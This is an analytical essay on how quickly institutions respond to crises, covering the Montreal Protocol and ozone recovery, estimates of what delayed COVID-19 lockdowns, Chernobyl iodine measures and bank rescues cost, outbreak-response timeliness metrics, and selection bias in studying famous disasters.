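Companies were closer to being able to replace CFCs than they admitted. They had identified possible substitutes during the 1970s, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could have some on the market in about five years if regulations made them worth selling. That September, the main American industry group supported an international limit on CFC growth. The companies feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone and leave them at a disadvantage against European rivals.

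### How much the hole contributed

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole did not drive the agreement. Negotiators left it out of their formal case because nobody had established its cause. Some scientists blamed the solar cycle, and others thought changing winds were bringing in air with little ozone. An expedition to Antarctica in 1986 found chlorine chemistry that pointed to CFCs, but the strongest evidence came from a NASA aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987. On one of the decisive flights, on 16 September, its instruments recorded ozone dropping sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal that same day, two weeks before the expedition announced its first results.

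Karen Litfin, a political scientist, gives the hole a much larger role in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). On her account, it made precaution respectable even though nobody cited it as proof. Delegates could agree to leave the hole out of the models, but they could hardly forget that it had shown the ozone layer could change suddenly in a way no model predicted. That made it harder to argue for waiting until the models improved.

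These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Benedick is persuasive on timing, because the conference was planned before the discovery, but the hole may still have affected how much governments agreed to. In 1984 the official predictions were mild and European governments wanted little more than a freeze, yet three years later they accepted a 50% cut. American pressure and fear of unilateral American rules also help explain that change, and a single treaty doesn't provide enough evidence to separate the causes. Without the hole, governments would probably still have agreed to a protocol around 1987, but a weaker one.

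The hole's influence is much easier to see after Montreal, once scientists had explained what caused the hole. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in CFCs. On 15 March a panel of over 100 scientists reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. DuPont announced on 24 March that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

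### A treaty that governments could tighten

The protocol's first targets were modest. Industrial countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels starting in July 1989, then cut it by 20% starting in 1993 and by 50% starting in 1998. Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years. The EPA estimated that these targets were not enough even to stabilise the atmosphere, and some negotiators knew this.

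But the treaty's targets were also unusually easy to change. Expert panels would assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments could then adjust the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. If they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote was enough, provided the countries in favor accounted for at least half of consumption. An adjustment bound every member, even those that had voted against it, and took effect six months after formal notice without national ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which each country had to ratify.

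In London in June 1990, 33 months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, governments both adjusted and amended it. They replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, added other chemicals, and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. The adjustments took effect in March 1991. The amendment had to wait until enough countries had ratified it, and took effect 17 months later, in August 1992. In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments moved the CFC phase-out date for industrial countries from 2000 to 1996.

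Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the technology panels. Their members included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which uses they could give up and how soon. Electronics makers, for example, found they could clean circuit boards without CFCs, or skip the cleaning. Each round of limits created a market for alternatives, which made the next round of limits cheaper to meet.

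The protocol's review procedure comes close to adaptive planning. It fixed when governments would review the limits but not which findings would lead to which cuts, so every tightening still needed a political decision. Governments made those decisions quickly because the evidence showed worsening damage while the costs of cuts were falling. The procedure would have been much less impressive if costs had been rising.

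By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Models of a world without the Montreal Protocol show far greater ozone loss.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Countries report their own production under the protocol, and by 2010 reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. Old foam and equipment still leaked it, but those leaks should have declined slowly.

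In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the gas's concentration was still falling, but after 2012 only about half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Part of the delay came from ruling out other explanations, since changing winds in the stratosphere can also alter concentrations at the surface. The pattern pointed to new production in eastern Asia.

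Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had told its investigators they were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions were back to about their level before the rise by 2019.

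It therefore took more than five years to detect and publish the violation, and about one more year to end most of it. Ending most of it that quickly is impressive for a treaty with no inspectors of its own. Detection would have taken longer if the factories had been somewhere without monitoring stations downwind, because Rigby's team needed those stations to find the source.

Large parts of the world still have no such stations. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed building more, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements with the host countries. The Ozone Secretariat also describes a continuing gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now controls. Governments responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis. The existing network is also shrinking,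 and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warns that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### When the ozone layer will recover

The ozone hole reached its largest recorded size on 9 September 2000, almost 13 years after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The lowest ozone reading over the South Pole, 92 Dobson units, came in October 2006, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). Chlorine from ozone-depleting chemicals peaked in the Antarctic stratosphere around 2000 and has since declined by about a third.

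The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the weakest in over two decades, whereas NOAA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years. An official who watched only the size of the hole could have concluded in 2025 that the problem was nearly over and a year later that the treaty had failed. The difference was mostly due to weather, because an unusually strong polar vortex kept a larger area cold in 2026. At the chlorine levels of 2000, the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger. As with Dutch sea defences, the driving force, in this case chlorine, gives a clearer signal than the damage.

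The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to their policies, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Cassella's *NASA Confirms* (2026) reports that scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. A year earlier, NASA had expected it to recover in the late 2060s.

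One threat to these dates is an exemption in the treaty. Factories may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that these emissions are now delaying recovery. Together with pollution from space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Governments can tighten the rules again, but they first have to decide that the old assumption was wrong.

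Such a slow response was enough partly because of luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that bromine is far more destructive to ozone than chlorine. He thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

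### The intervals from hypothesis to recovery

The last two rows of the table measure the CFC-11 episode separately.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | US ban on most CFC spray cans, 1978 | About 4 years |
| Molina and Rowland's paper | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 13 years 3 months |
| Steep decline begins at Halley Bay, late 1970s | British paper, 16 May 1985 | More than 5 years |
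| Start of UNEP's negotiations, January 1982 | Vienna Convention, 22 March 1985 | 3 years 2 months |
| British paper | Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months |
| Montreal Protocol | First limits take effect, July 1989 | 1 year 9 months |
| Montreal Protocol | CFC phase-out in industrial countries, January 1996 | 8 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Peak of Antarctic chlorine, about 2000 | About 13 years |
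| Peak of Antarctic chlorine | Expected Antarctic recovery, 2066 or later | At least 66 years |
| CFC-11 emissions rise, after 2012 | Publication, May 2018 | More than 5 years |
| Publication of the CFC-11 findings | Emissions back near earlier level, 2019 | About 1 year |

Governments acted on the 1974 hypothesis within four years, so it was a usable signal, and response latency should be measured from then. Chlorine over Antarctica began to fall about 26 years after the hypothesis, and the treaty came halfway through that period. Measuring from the British paper instead shortens the latency to about 15 years, nearly all of it the time factories took to change and the atmosphere took to respond.

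## Estimates of what delay cost

The four histories show how long institutions took to respond, but the harm caused by delay depends on what would have happened if they had acted sooner. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it with counterfactual models. They fit a model to what happened, change the date of an action, rerun the model and compare the results.

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used an unusually simple method to estimate the effect of delay in England's first wave. They found that confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by about 6% a day once voluntary distancing had taken effect, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. They then ran 100,000 simulations with the same growth rates, but with both distancing and lockdown taking effect a week earlier. The simulations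 produced 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June.

The growth formula gives the same answer by hand. A week of growth at 21% a day multiplies cases by 1.21⁷, or about 3.8, so removing that week leaves about 26% of the cases. The simulation adds a range of uncertainty, but its main result follows from the early growth rate and from the assumption that government measures caused each slowdown, which is the main point critics dispute.

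### One week in March 2020

The best-known estimate is that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if lockdown had come a week earlier. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry took this figure from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, most of them at Imperial College London, modelled how the virus spread among age groups and in care homes in seven English regions. They fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital patients and test results, then ran it with lockdown a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. Even if all the model's assumptions are right, the number of deaths avoided could have been between about 10,000 and 33,000.

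Some of those assumptions are strong. The trend in transmission could change on only 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements or new rules. The model also left out travel between regions and treated all the care homes in a region as one. Care homes may partly explain why Knock and colleagues estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths by about half, while Arnold and colleagues estimated about three-quarters. In Knock and colleagues' model, infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown began, whereas Arnold and colleagues assumed that deaths would fall in proportion to confirmed cases.

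Knock and colleagues estimate that locking England down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, while waiting another week would have added about 84,000, bringing the total to 132,800. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have had a much smaller effect, preventing about 8,300 deaths by early December. They warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came sooner, so some of the 23,000 deaths might only have been postponed.

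The inquiry's executive summary said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have saved these lives. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected that this overstated the certainty in a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19*. It had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Moving the lockdown alone would presumably have saved fewer people, because the virus would have spread unchecked for a week longer. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by the finding that lockdown came a week late, which he said rested on all the evidence.

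*Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a May 2020 study by Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University, made a comparable estimate. They modelled 3,142 counties, using data on commuting and other travel, and estimated how transmission fell from 15 March. They found that starting the same decline a week earlier would have prevented about 35,000 deaths by 3 May, or 54% of those reported, with a range of 44% to 64%. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89%. Reviewers for Johns Hopkins thought the study less useful because it lumped all the control measures together, so a governor could not use it to decide whether to close schools or order people to stay at home.

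The Columbia team also simulated what would happen if states relaxed their restrictions and infections began to grow again. Confirmed cases would keep falling for almost two weeks, which would look like success. If officials then took three weeks to restore controls instead of two, about 32,000 more people would die by 1 July.

Comparisons between countries do not need a model of the epidemic. Piovani and colleagues compared 37 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to a University of Washington summary. Each day's delay in banning mass gatherings was associated with 7% more deaths, and each day's delay in closing schools with 4.4% more. They estimated that doing both a week earlier would have reduced deaths by about 44% on average. That is close to the English and American results, but as with the Independent Panel's 28 countries, early action may partly be a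 sign of better government.

### Had people already changed their behaviour?

People in Britain had begun to stay at home before the law required it. If that was enough to make infections start falling, the models overestimate the lockdown's effect.

In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from dates of death to estimate when those people caught the virus. He concluded that fatal infections were probably already falling before the full lockdown on 24 March. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the Imperial model, letting transmission change whenever the data suggested it and correcting the figures for how long people took to develop symptoms and reach hospital. In their version, each infected person was probably infecting fewer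 than one other on average some days before lockdown. A survey that asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms began also suggested that infections were falling before lockdown.

Wood and Wit conclude that the Imperial model gives "no sound basis" for estimating deaths under a different lockdown date. In March 2020 the government launched an information campaign, told sick people to isolate, advised everyone to work from home, closed schools and then ordered a lockdown, all within three weeks. Wood and Wit doubt that anyone can work out for certain which of these measures reversed the epidemic's growth, though they do not claim that lockdown had no effect.

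Their objection is much stronger against the claim that compulsion saved 23,000 lives than against the claim that delay caused deaths. If voluntary changes stopped the growth, the same changes a week earlier would still have prevented many deaths, and the Imperial scenario did move the voluntary measures earlier. Nobody knows whether the government could have brought those changes forward. People may have stayed at home because of its advice or because of reports from Italian hospitals, and in early March they had less reason to be frightened.

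The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejects the criticism that the four governments were wrong to impose the lockdown. It found that they had clear and compelling advice to do so, and that without a lockdown the growth in infections would have caused an unacceptable loss of life. If Wood is right, the finding about loss of life is doubtful, but the finding about the advice still holds. Ministers had no survey of infections that could reveal a decline, and hospital admissions would have shown it only later. Hallett also insists that the inquiry does not advocate lockdowns.

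None of these death counts includes the harm done by restrictions. Wood and Wit cite estimates that the 2008 economic shock eventually took at least 9 million years of life from the UK population, compared with about 3 million for a barely controlled COVID-19 epidemic. They treat this as an indication of the size of the risk, not as a forecast. But acting earlier need not mean more restriction. In Arnold and colleagues' simulation, starting a lockdown a week sooner brought daily cases down to the same low level in 35 days instead of 69.

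### Thyroid cancer and contaminated milk

The clearest lasting harm to the public from Chernobyl is thyroid cancer in people who were children in 1986. The reactor released iodine-131, which fell on pasture and reached children through the milk of cows that grazed there. The thyroid gland collects iodine to make hormones, and it absorbs radioactive iodine just as it does ordinary iodine. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so most of the danger from milk, and the chance to prevent it, passed within weeks.

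The UN radiation committee UNSCEAR reported in 2018 that doctors had diagnosed about 19,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the Chernobyl accident and lived in Belarus, Ukraine or the worst-affected parts of Russia. It attributed about a quarter of them, or nearly 5,000, to radiation, with a range of 7% to 50%. The rest would have occurred anyway or were found because doctors were checking more carefully. Few people die of thyroid cancer when it is treated. Most of these children lived outside the evacuated area, so evacuating Pripyat a day sooner would have prevented few of the cancers, while a prompt warning about contaminated milk could have prevented many more.

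Poland is the usual example of a faster response. Its monitoring stations detected the fallout on 28 April, and the next day the government began handing out stable iodine, which fills the thyroid so it absorbs less radioactive iodine. Janusz Nauman and Jan Wolff (1993) report in *Iodide prophylaxis in Poland after the Chernobyl reactor accident* that about 10.5 million children and 7 million adults received a dose, most of them within three days. The government also kept cows off fresh grass and supplied powdered milk for small children. Poland did not have an epidemic of childhood thyroid cancer like the one in Belarus.

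Poland would have had far fewer cancers than Belarus even without the iodine tablets, because much less fallout reached it. Children in the worst-hit parts of Belarus received many times the dose that Polish children would have received with no protection. Poland's controls on milk also make it hard to isolate the effect of the iodine.

Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2005) provide better evidence in *Risk of thyroid cancer after exposure to 131I in childhood*. They compared 276 people in Belarus and Russia who had developed thyroid cancer after the Chernobyl accident with 1,300 who had not. Risk rose steeply with radiation dose, and the radiation-related risk among people who had taken iodine supplements was about a third of that among people who had not. The range around that estimate is wide, and it does not measure the benefit of taking iodine on the first day, because some people took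 the supplements well after the accident.

### The economy without a rescue

Estimates for the financial crisis usually compare the rescue with no rescue at all. The best-known are by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, and Mark Zandi, chief economist of the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics. In *The Financial Crisis* (2015) they used the firm's model to simulate the American economy without the bank rescue, the fiscal stimulus or the Fed's emergency measures. In the simulation, output fell by almost 14%, compared with an actual fall of about 4%, and unemployment peaked near 16% instead of 10%.

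John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, had already criticised an earlier version in 2010. He objected that Blinder and Zandi ran the policies through one model and reported the results, without examining what the policies had done. A model built on the assumption that public spending raises output will always predict that removing the spending lowers it. Taylor also thinks the government's unpredictable interventions helped cause the panic, so in his view the rescue may partly have repaired damage that officials had done.

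Other evidence suggests that the rescue helped, but doesn't show by how much. In *Evidence on Outcomes*, Liang, McConnell and Swagel (2018) reviewed studies that compared securities eligible for the emergency programmes with similar ones that were not. They report that borrowing costs generally fell more for the eligible securities. They also note that American output per person fell by 5.5%, compared with an average of 9.6% in past banking crises in advanced economies. All three worked at the Fed or the Treasury during the crisis, so they were partly assessing their own work.

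None of this evidence measures the harm done by a month's delay. Liang and colleagues think the outcome was probably worse because officials lacked the power to put capital into banks until 3 October 2008, but they do not estimate how much worse. Estimates of what would have happened without a rescue are also a poor guide to the effects of a late one, since Congress would hardly have let unemployment approach 16% without acting.

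### The atmosphere without a treaty

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years, once the air there was cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

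Extra ultraviolet light would also have damaged plants. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century. The carbon dioxide left in the air would have warmed the planet by a further 0.5 to 1°C. Both estimates are less certain than the estimate of ozone loss, because nobody has observed how forests grow under so much ultraviolet light.

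Both studies assume that production of the chemicals would have grown uninterrupted for decades. That assumption is reasonable for measuring what the chemicals could do, but implausible as a forecast of what people would have done, because skin cancer and failing crops would have forced governments to act long before two-thirds of the ozone layer had gone. The treaty's benefit is the difference between what happened under the 1987 protocol and what would have happened if governments had acted later.

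### The price of a day and the price of a year

| Crisis | What the estimate compares | Result | Timescale on which delay mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in England | Measures a week earlier | About 23,000 fewer deaths | Days |
| Chernobyl | Iodine supplements or none | About a third of the radiation-related thyroid cancer risk | Hours or days for tablets, weeks for milk |
| Financial crisis | No rescue | Output falls by almost 14% instead of about 4% | Months before the panic, days during it |
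| Ozone depletion | No treaty | 67% of ozone lost by 2065 | Years |

Only the first row measures delay directly. It works out to about 3,300 deaths for each day of that week and about 12,000 a day for the week after.

Confirmed COVID-19 cases in England grew by 21% a day, while Newman and colleagues simulated CFC production growing by 3% a year. At those rates, cases grew as much in one week as CFC production would have in about 45 years. An extra month of negotiation over CFCs therefore did very little harm, but a month's delay in March 2020 would have been catastrophic. However, the CFCs emitted during a year's delay stay in the air for decades, and slow growth in a cause can still lead to sudden harm, as in the simulated collapse of the ozone layer over the tropics.

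### Was earlier action possible?

A counterfactual model changes the date of a decision and holds everything else fixed, but the actual date depended on what officials knew, what powers they had and what the public would accept. In the scenario behind the 23,000 figure, the British government advises people to keep their distance on 9 March, but its own advisers did not realise until 13 March that the existing plan would fail. To act by 9 March, the government would have had to recognise the danger sooner, not just decide faster once it had. That probably would have required more tests in February.

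Congress probably would not have passed the bank rescue in the spring of 2008, since the House rejected it even two weeks after Lehman failed, when markets were already in a panic. Liang and colleagues add that officials worried about a political backlash and about starting a panic by asking for help.

Poland's iodine campaign after Chernobyl is good evidence that a government could act faster, though it may provide little evidence about cancer. Poland was a Soviet ally with a secretive government of its own, and Moscow had told it nothing. It still began giving children iodine the day after its instruments detected the fallout.

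## Response times across many outbreaks and banking crises

COVID-19, the collapse of Lehman Brothers, Chernobyl and the ozone hole are all famous, so they may not be typical. Most outbreaks stay small, and most failing banks close without a panic. If institutions usually respond in time, these four cases make them look slower than they are. Epidemiologists and economists have collected dates for hundreds of less famous outbreaks and banking crises, which can be used to partly check this.

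### The 7-1-7 target

The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives proposed the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks in 2021. It allows seven days from the start of an outbreak for someone to record it, one day to notify the responsible health authority, and seven more days to complete the early response. That response consists of up to seven actions, including sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, protecting hospital staff and patients, and warning the public.

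The developers based these limits on past performance and the incubation periods of common diseases, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They wanted a target that most health services could reach with effort. Fifteen days may still be too slow for some outbreaks, since an outbreak whose cases double every three days grows 32-fold in that time.

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, tested the target on 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The median event took six days to detect, less than a day to notify and eight days to complete the early response. Only 11 of the 41 met all three limits. Later studies used the same target on more events:

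| Study | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Early response in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, 5 countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| 7-1-7 Alliance, 18 countries | 148 | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The middle row comes from the 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025). In both multi-country studies, the response was the stage that health services most often failed to finish on time, though they rarely failed to start it. Bochner and colleagues found that officials took some action within a day of notification in 80% of events, then ran short of money, laboratory results or supplies. Nigeria cut its median response time from six days to two by setting up a fund that investigators could draw on immediately.

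Thailand's results look much better, but *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) calculates the full result for only 827 of its 1,435 events, because the others lacked dates. If all the others had failed, the share meeting all three limits would be 29%, about the same as elsewhere. Two-thirds of the Thai events were single cases, which are presumably easier to handle than a spreading outbreak. Thailand did best with the diseases it considers most dangerous, such as Ebola and MERS. The law requires health workers to report these within three hours and investigate within 12, and teams completed the early response on time in 99% of the events involving these diseases that had usable dates.

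Part of the delay occurs before any institution is involved. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarises five national studies, in which the most widespread obstacle was that patients waited to seek care.

The 7-1-7 intervals differ from response latency. They start when the outbreak does, which may be well before there is any usable signal, and end when officials have completed a list of tasks, whether or not cases have begun to fall. They also don't measure how long national leaders take to recognize the outbreak. The Wuhan hospital that told its district about unexplained pneumonia on 27 December 2019 may well have met the one-day limit for notification, but the most damaging delays came afterwards, among people with more authority.

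### Has detection become faster?

Detection seems to have improved since the 1990s. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) studied 347 outbreaks from WHO's public outbreak reports in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*. The median delay from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to the public hearing about it. They estimated that the delay before discovery shrank by about 5.5% a year, which would halve it in roughly 12 years. Delays of more than 102 days fell from an average of 2.5 a year to none after 2007.

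When Kluberg and colleagues tried other dates, the contrast between before and after was sharpest in 2005, which suggests that the revised International Health Regulations of 2007 were not the only cause. SARS and the spread of the internet had probably already made a difference. Progress also slowed after 2010.

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* reports that outbreaks between 1996 and 2009 became public about ten days sooner on average when nongovernmental sources announced them first than when governments did. The difference was not statistically significant, and governments were catching up.

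The improvement appears to have continued in Africa. Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, found that the median time to detection fell from 14 days in 2017 to seven in 2018 and four in 2019. But over the same years, the median time governments took to notify WHO after detection rose from one day to four, which offset some of the gain.

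The fall to four days is probably exaggerated. The data include only outbreaks reported by the end of 2019, so they miss any that began that autumn and went unnoticed until spring, which tends to make the latest year look faster than it was. Detection dates were also missing for 38% of the outbreaks. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) also found a median of four days, for 83 African outbreaks in 2024. But it counted an outbreak as detected when the first patient reached a health facility, even if nobody there recognised the disease, so the two figures are not comparable.

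### How long WHO took to declare emergencies

WHO's international alarms show no such steady improvement. The table starts each count when WHO first learned of the outbreak.

| Outbreak | WHO learns of it | PHEIC | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
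| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Bundibugyo virus (a relative of Ebola) | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

The table leaves out polio, Zika and the second mpox emergency (2024) because their first signals are harder to date.

By this measure COVID-19 was one of the faster declarations. A long interval can be justified, since a PHEIC requires a risk of international spread. In the Congolese outbreak of 2018, WHO and the government were already responding, and the expert committee advised against a declaration three times before recommending one. The West African delay is much harder to defend. The first known patient died on 28 December 2013, according to *The geography of waiting*, and by the time WHO was told, 85 days later, the virus had crossed two borders. WHO then took longer to declare an emergency than the affected countries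 had taken to discover the outbreak.

The May 2026 declaration was unusually quick. The first alert came on 5 May and concerned an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days, according to WHO's *EBOLA BUNDIBUGYO VIRUS DISEASE OUTBREAK* (2026). A laboratory identified the virus on 15 May. The director-general declared the emergency two days later, after consulting the affected countries (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The expert committee met only afterwards, whereas in January 2020 he had waited for a divided committee to agree. Ebola was also a known danger by 2026, unlike the new coronavirus in 2020.

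### Preparedness scores

If speed depends on preparation, countries that score well for preparedness should do better in a pandemic. The two main sets of scores before COVID-19 were WHO's Joint External Evaluation, in which experts rate a country's laboratories, surveillance and other capacities from 1 to 5, and the Global Health Security Index, which American researchers and the Economist Intelligence Unit first published in 2019. The index ranked the United States first of 195 countries, the United Kingdom second, New Zealand 35th and Viet Nam 50th.

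The Independent Panel found that these scores did not predict how well countries coped with COVID-19. It recommended measuring how systems work under real stress, including where coordination and decision-making might fail. A larger study of 177 countries in the *Lancet* by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) also found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or the proportion of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

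Jorge Ledesma and colleagues disputed this in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, so they have older populations and count their deaths more completely, both of which make their record look worse. When the researchers used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age, countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower mortality. The correction is reasonable, although some of the researchers had helped create the index. It weakens the claim that preparedness made no difference, but it does not show that the scores measure speed, because a country with good hospitals can keep more patients alive even if its government acts late.

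Bochner and colleagues provide more direct evidence about speed. They took 291 factors that had slowed or helped the response to their 41 events and looked for each one in the Joint External Evaluation. They found a match for 85% of them, so the evaluation mostly covers relevant capacities. It omits, among other things, public trust, mobile phone coverage, access to conflict zones and whether staff were already busy with COVID-19. Of the factors they could score, 81% required a 4 or 5, so a middling score may do little to predict whether a country will respond quickly.

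Practice may matter more than either index reflects. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* covers 81 outbreaks in Uganda between 2018 and 2022. It identifies frequent experience with similar outbreaks as one of the two best predictors of a fast response. The other was whether the disease was a viral haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola, which people fear and for which Uganda had prepared. Britain's influenza plans helped much less against COVID-19 in 2020.

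### Banking crises

The standard database on banking crises is by the economists Luc Laeven of the European Central Bank and Fabian Valencia of the IMF. Their 2018 paper, *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited*, lists 151 crises between 1970 and 2017. Most of those before 2008 were in low- and middle-income countries.

To count as a crisis, an episode normally needs both significant distress in the banking system, such as runs or heavy losses, and significant government intervention. Laeven and Valencia call intervention significant if a government used at least three of six measures:

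- freezing deposits or closing the banks temporarily
- nationalising important banks
- spending at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks
- extensive liquidity support, meaning emergency lending worth at least 5% of deposits and foreign liabilities
- guaranteeing banks' debts
- buying at least 5% of GDP in bank assets

Very severe losses are enough without the intervention, for example if more than 20% of all loans go bad.

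An earlier paper by the same economists, *Resolution of Banking Crises* (2010), compared the timing of two of these steps. In past crises, governments put new capital into the banking system as a whole (comprehensive recapitalisation) about a year after liquidity support became extensive. In the crises of 2007–2009, the two steps came at about the same time. This suggests that governments had become much quicker to accept that banks had lost money and were not just short of cash. The countries hit in 2007–2009 were also richer on average, and could borrow more easily to pay for a rescue.

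But both dates mark government actions, so the interval between them leaves out the time before a government did anything large. In the United States, almost 14 months passed between the first emergency loans and the rescue act. A government that delays both its emergency lending and its recapitalisation can even appear fast, because the interval starts late.

The definition causes a similar problem when measuring speed from the start of a crisis. Laeven and Valencia date a crisis to the first year that meets both conditions, so if banks are in distress for two years before the government intervenes, those years may not count as part of the crisis. They also deliberately set high thresholds to exclude governments that used some of the measures pre-emptively. This makes sense for studying the costs of severe crises, but it removes the cases in which early action may have worked.

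Other economists have dated crises without relying on the policy response. Matthew Baron and colleagues looked for large falls in bank share prices in 46 countries and found that these usually came before panics. The date of such a fall would be a better starting point for measuring response times, though the data cover far fewer countries.

### Why famous crises make institutions look slow

Studying only famous cases causes the same kind of omission. Suppose that authorities respond quickly to 900 of 1,000 outbreaks and slowly to the other 100, and that disaster follows 1% of the quick responses and 30% of the slow ones. That makes 9 disasters after quick responses and 30 after slow ones. A historian who studies only these 39 disasters will find that authorities were slow in 77% of them, although they were slow in only 10% of all outbreaks.

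If authorities are instead slow half the time, 5 disasters will follow quick responses and 150 will follow slow ones, so 97% of disasters will follow a slow response. If the historian picks four disasters at random, the chance that all four followed slow responses is about 35% in the first scenario and 88% in the second. Slow responses are five times as common in the second scenario, but picking four disasters that all followed slow responses is only about 2.5 times as likely, so famous disasters are weak evidence about how often institutions are slow.

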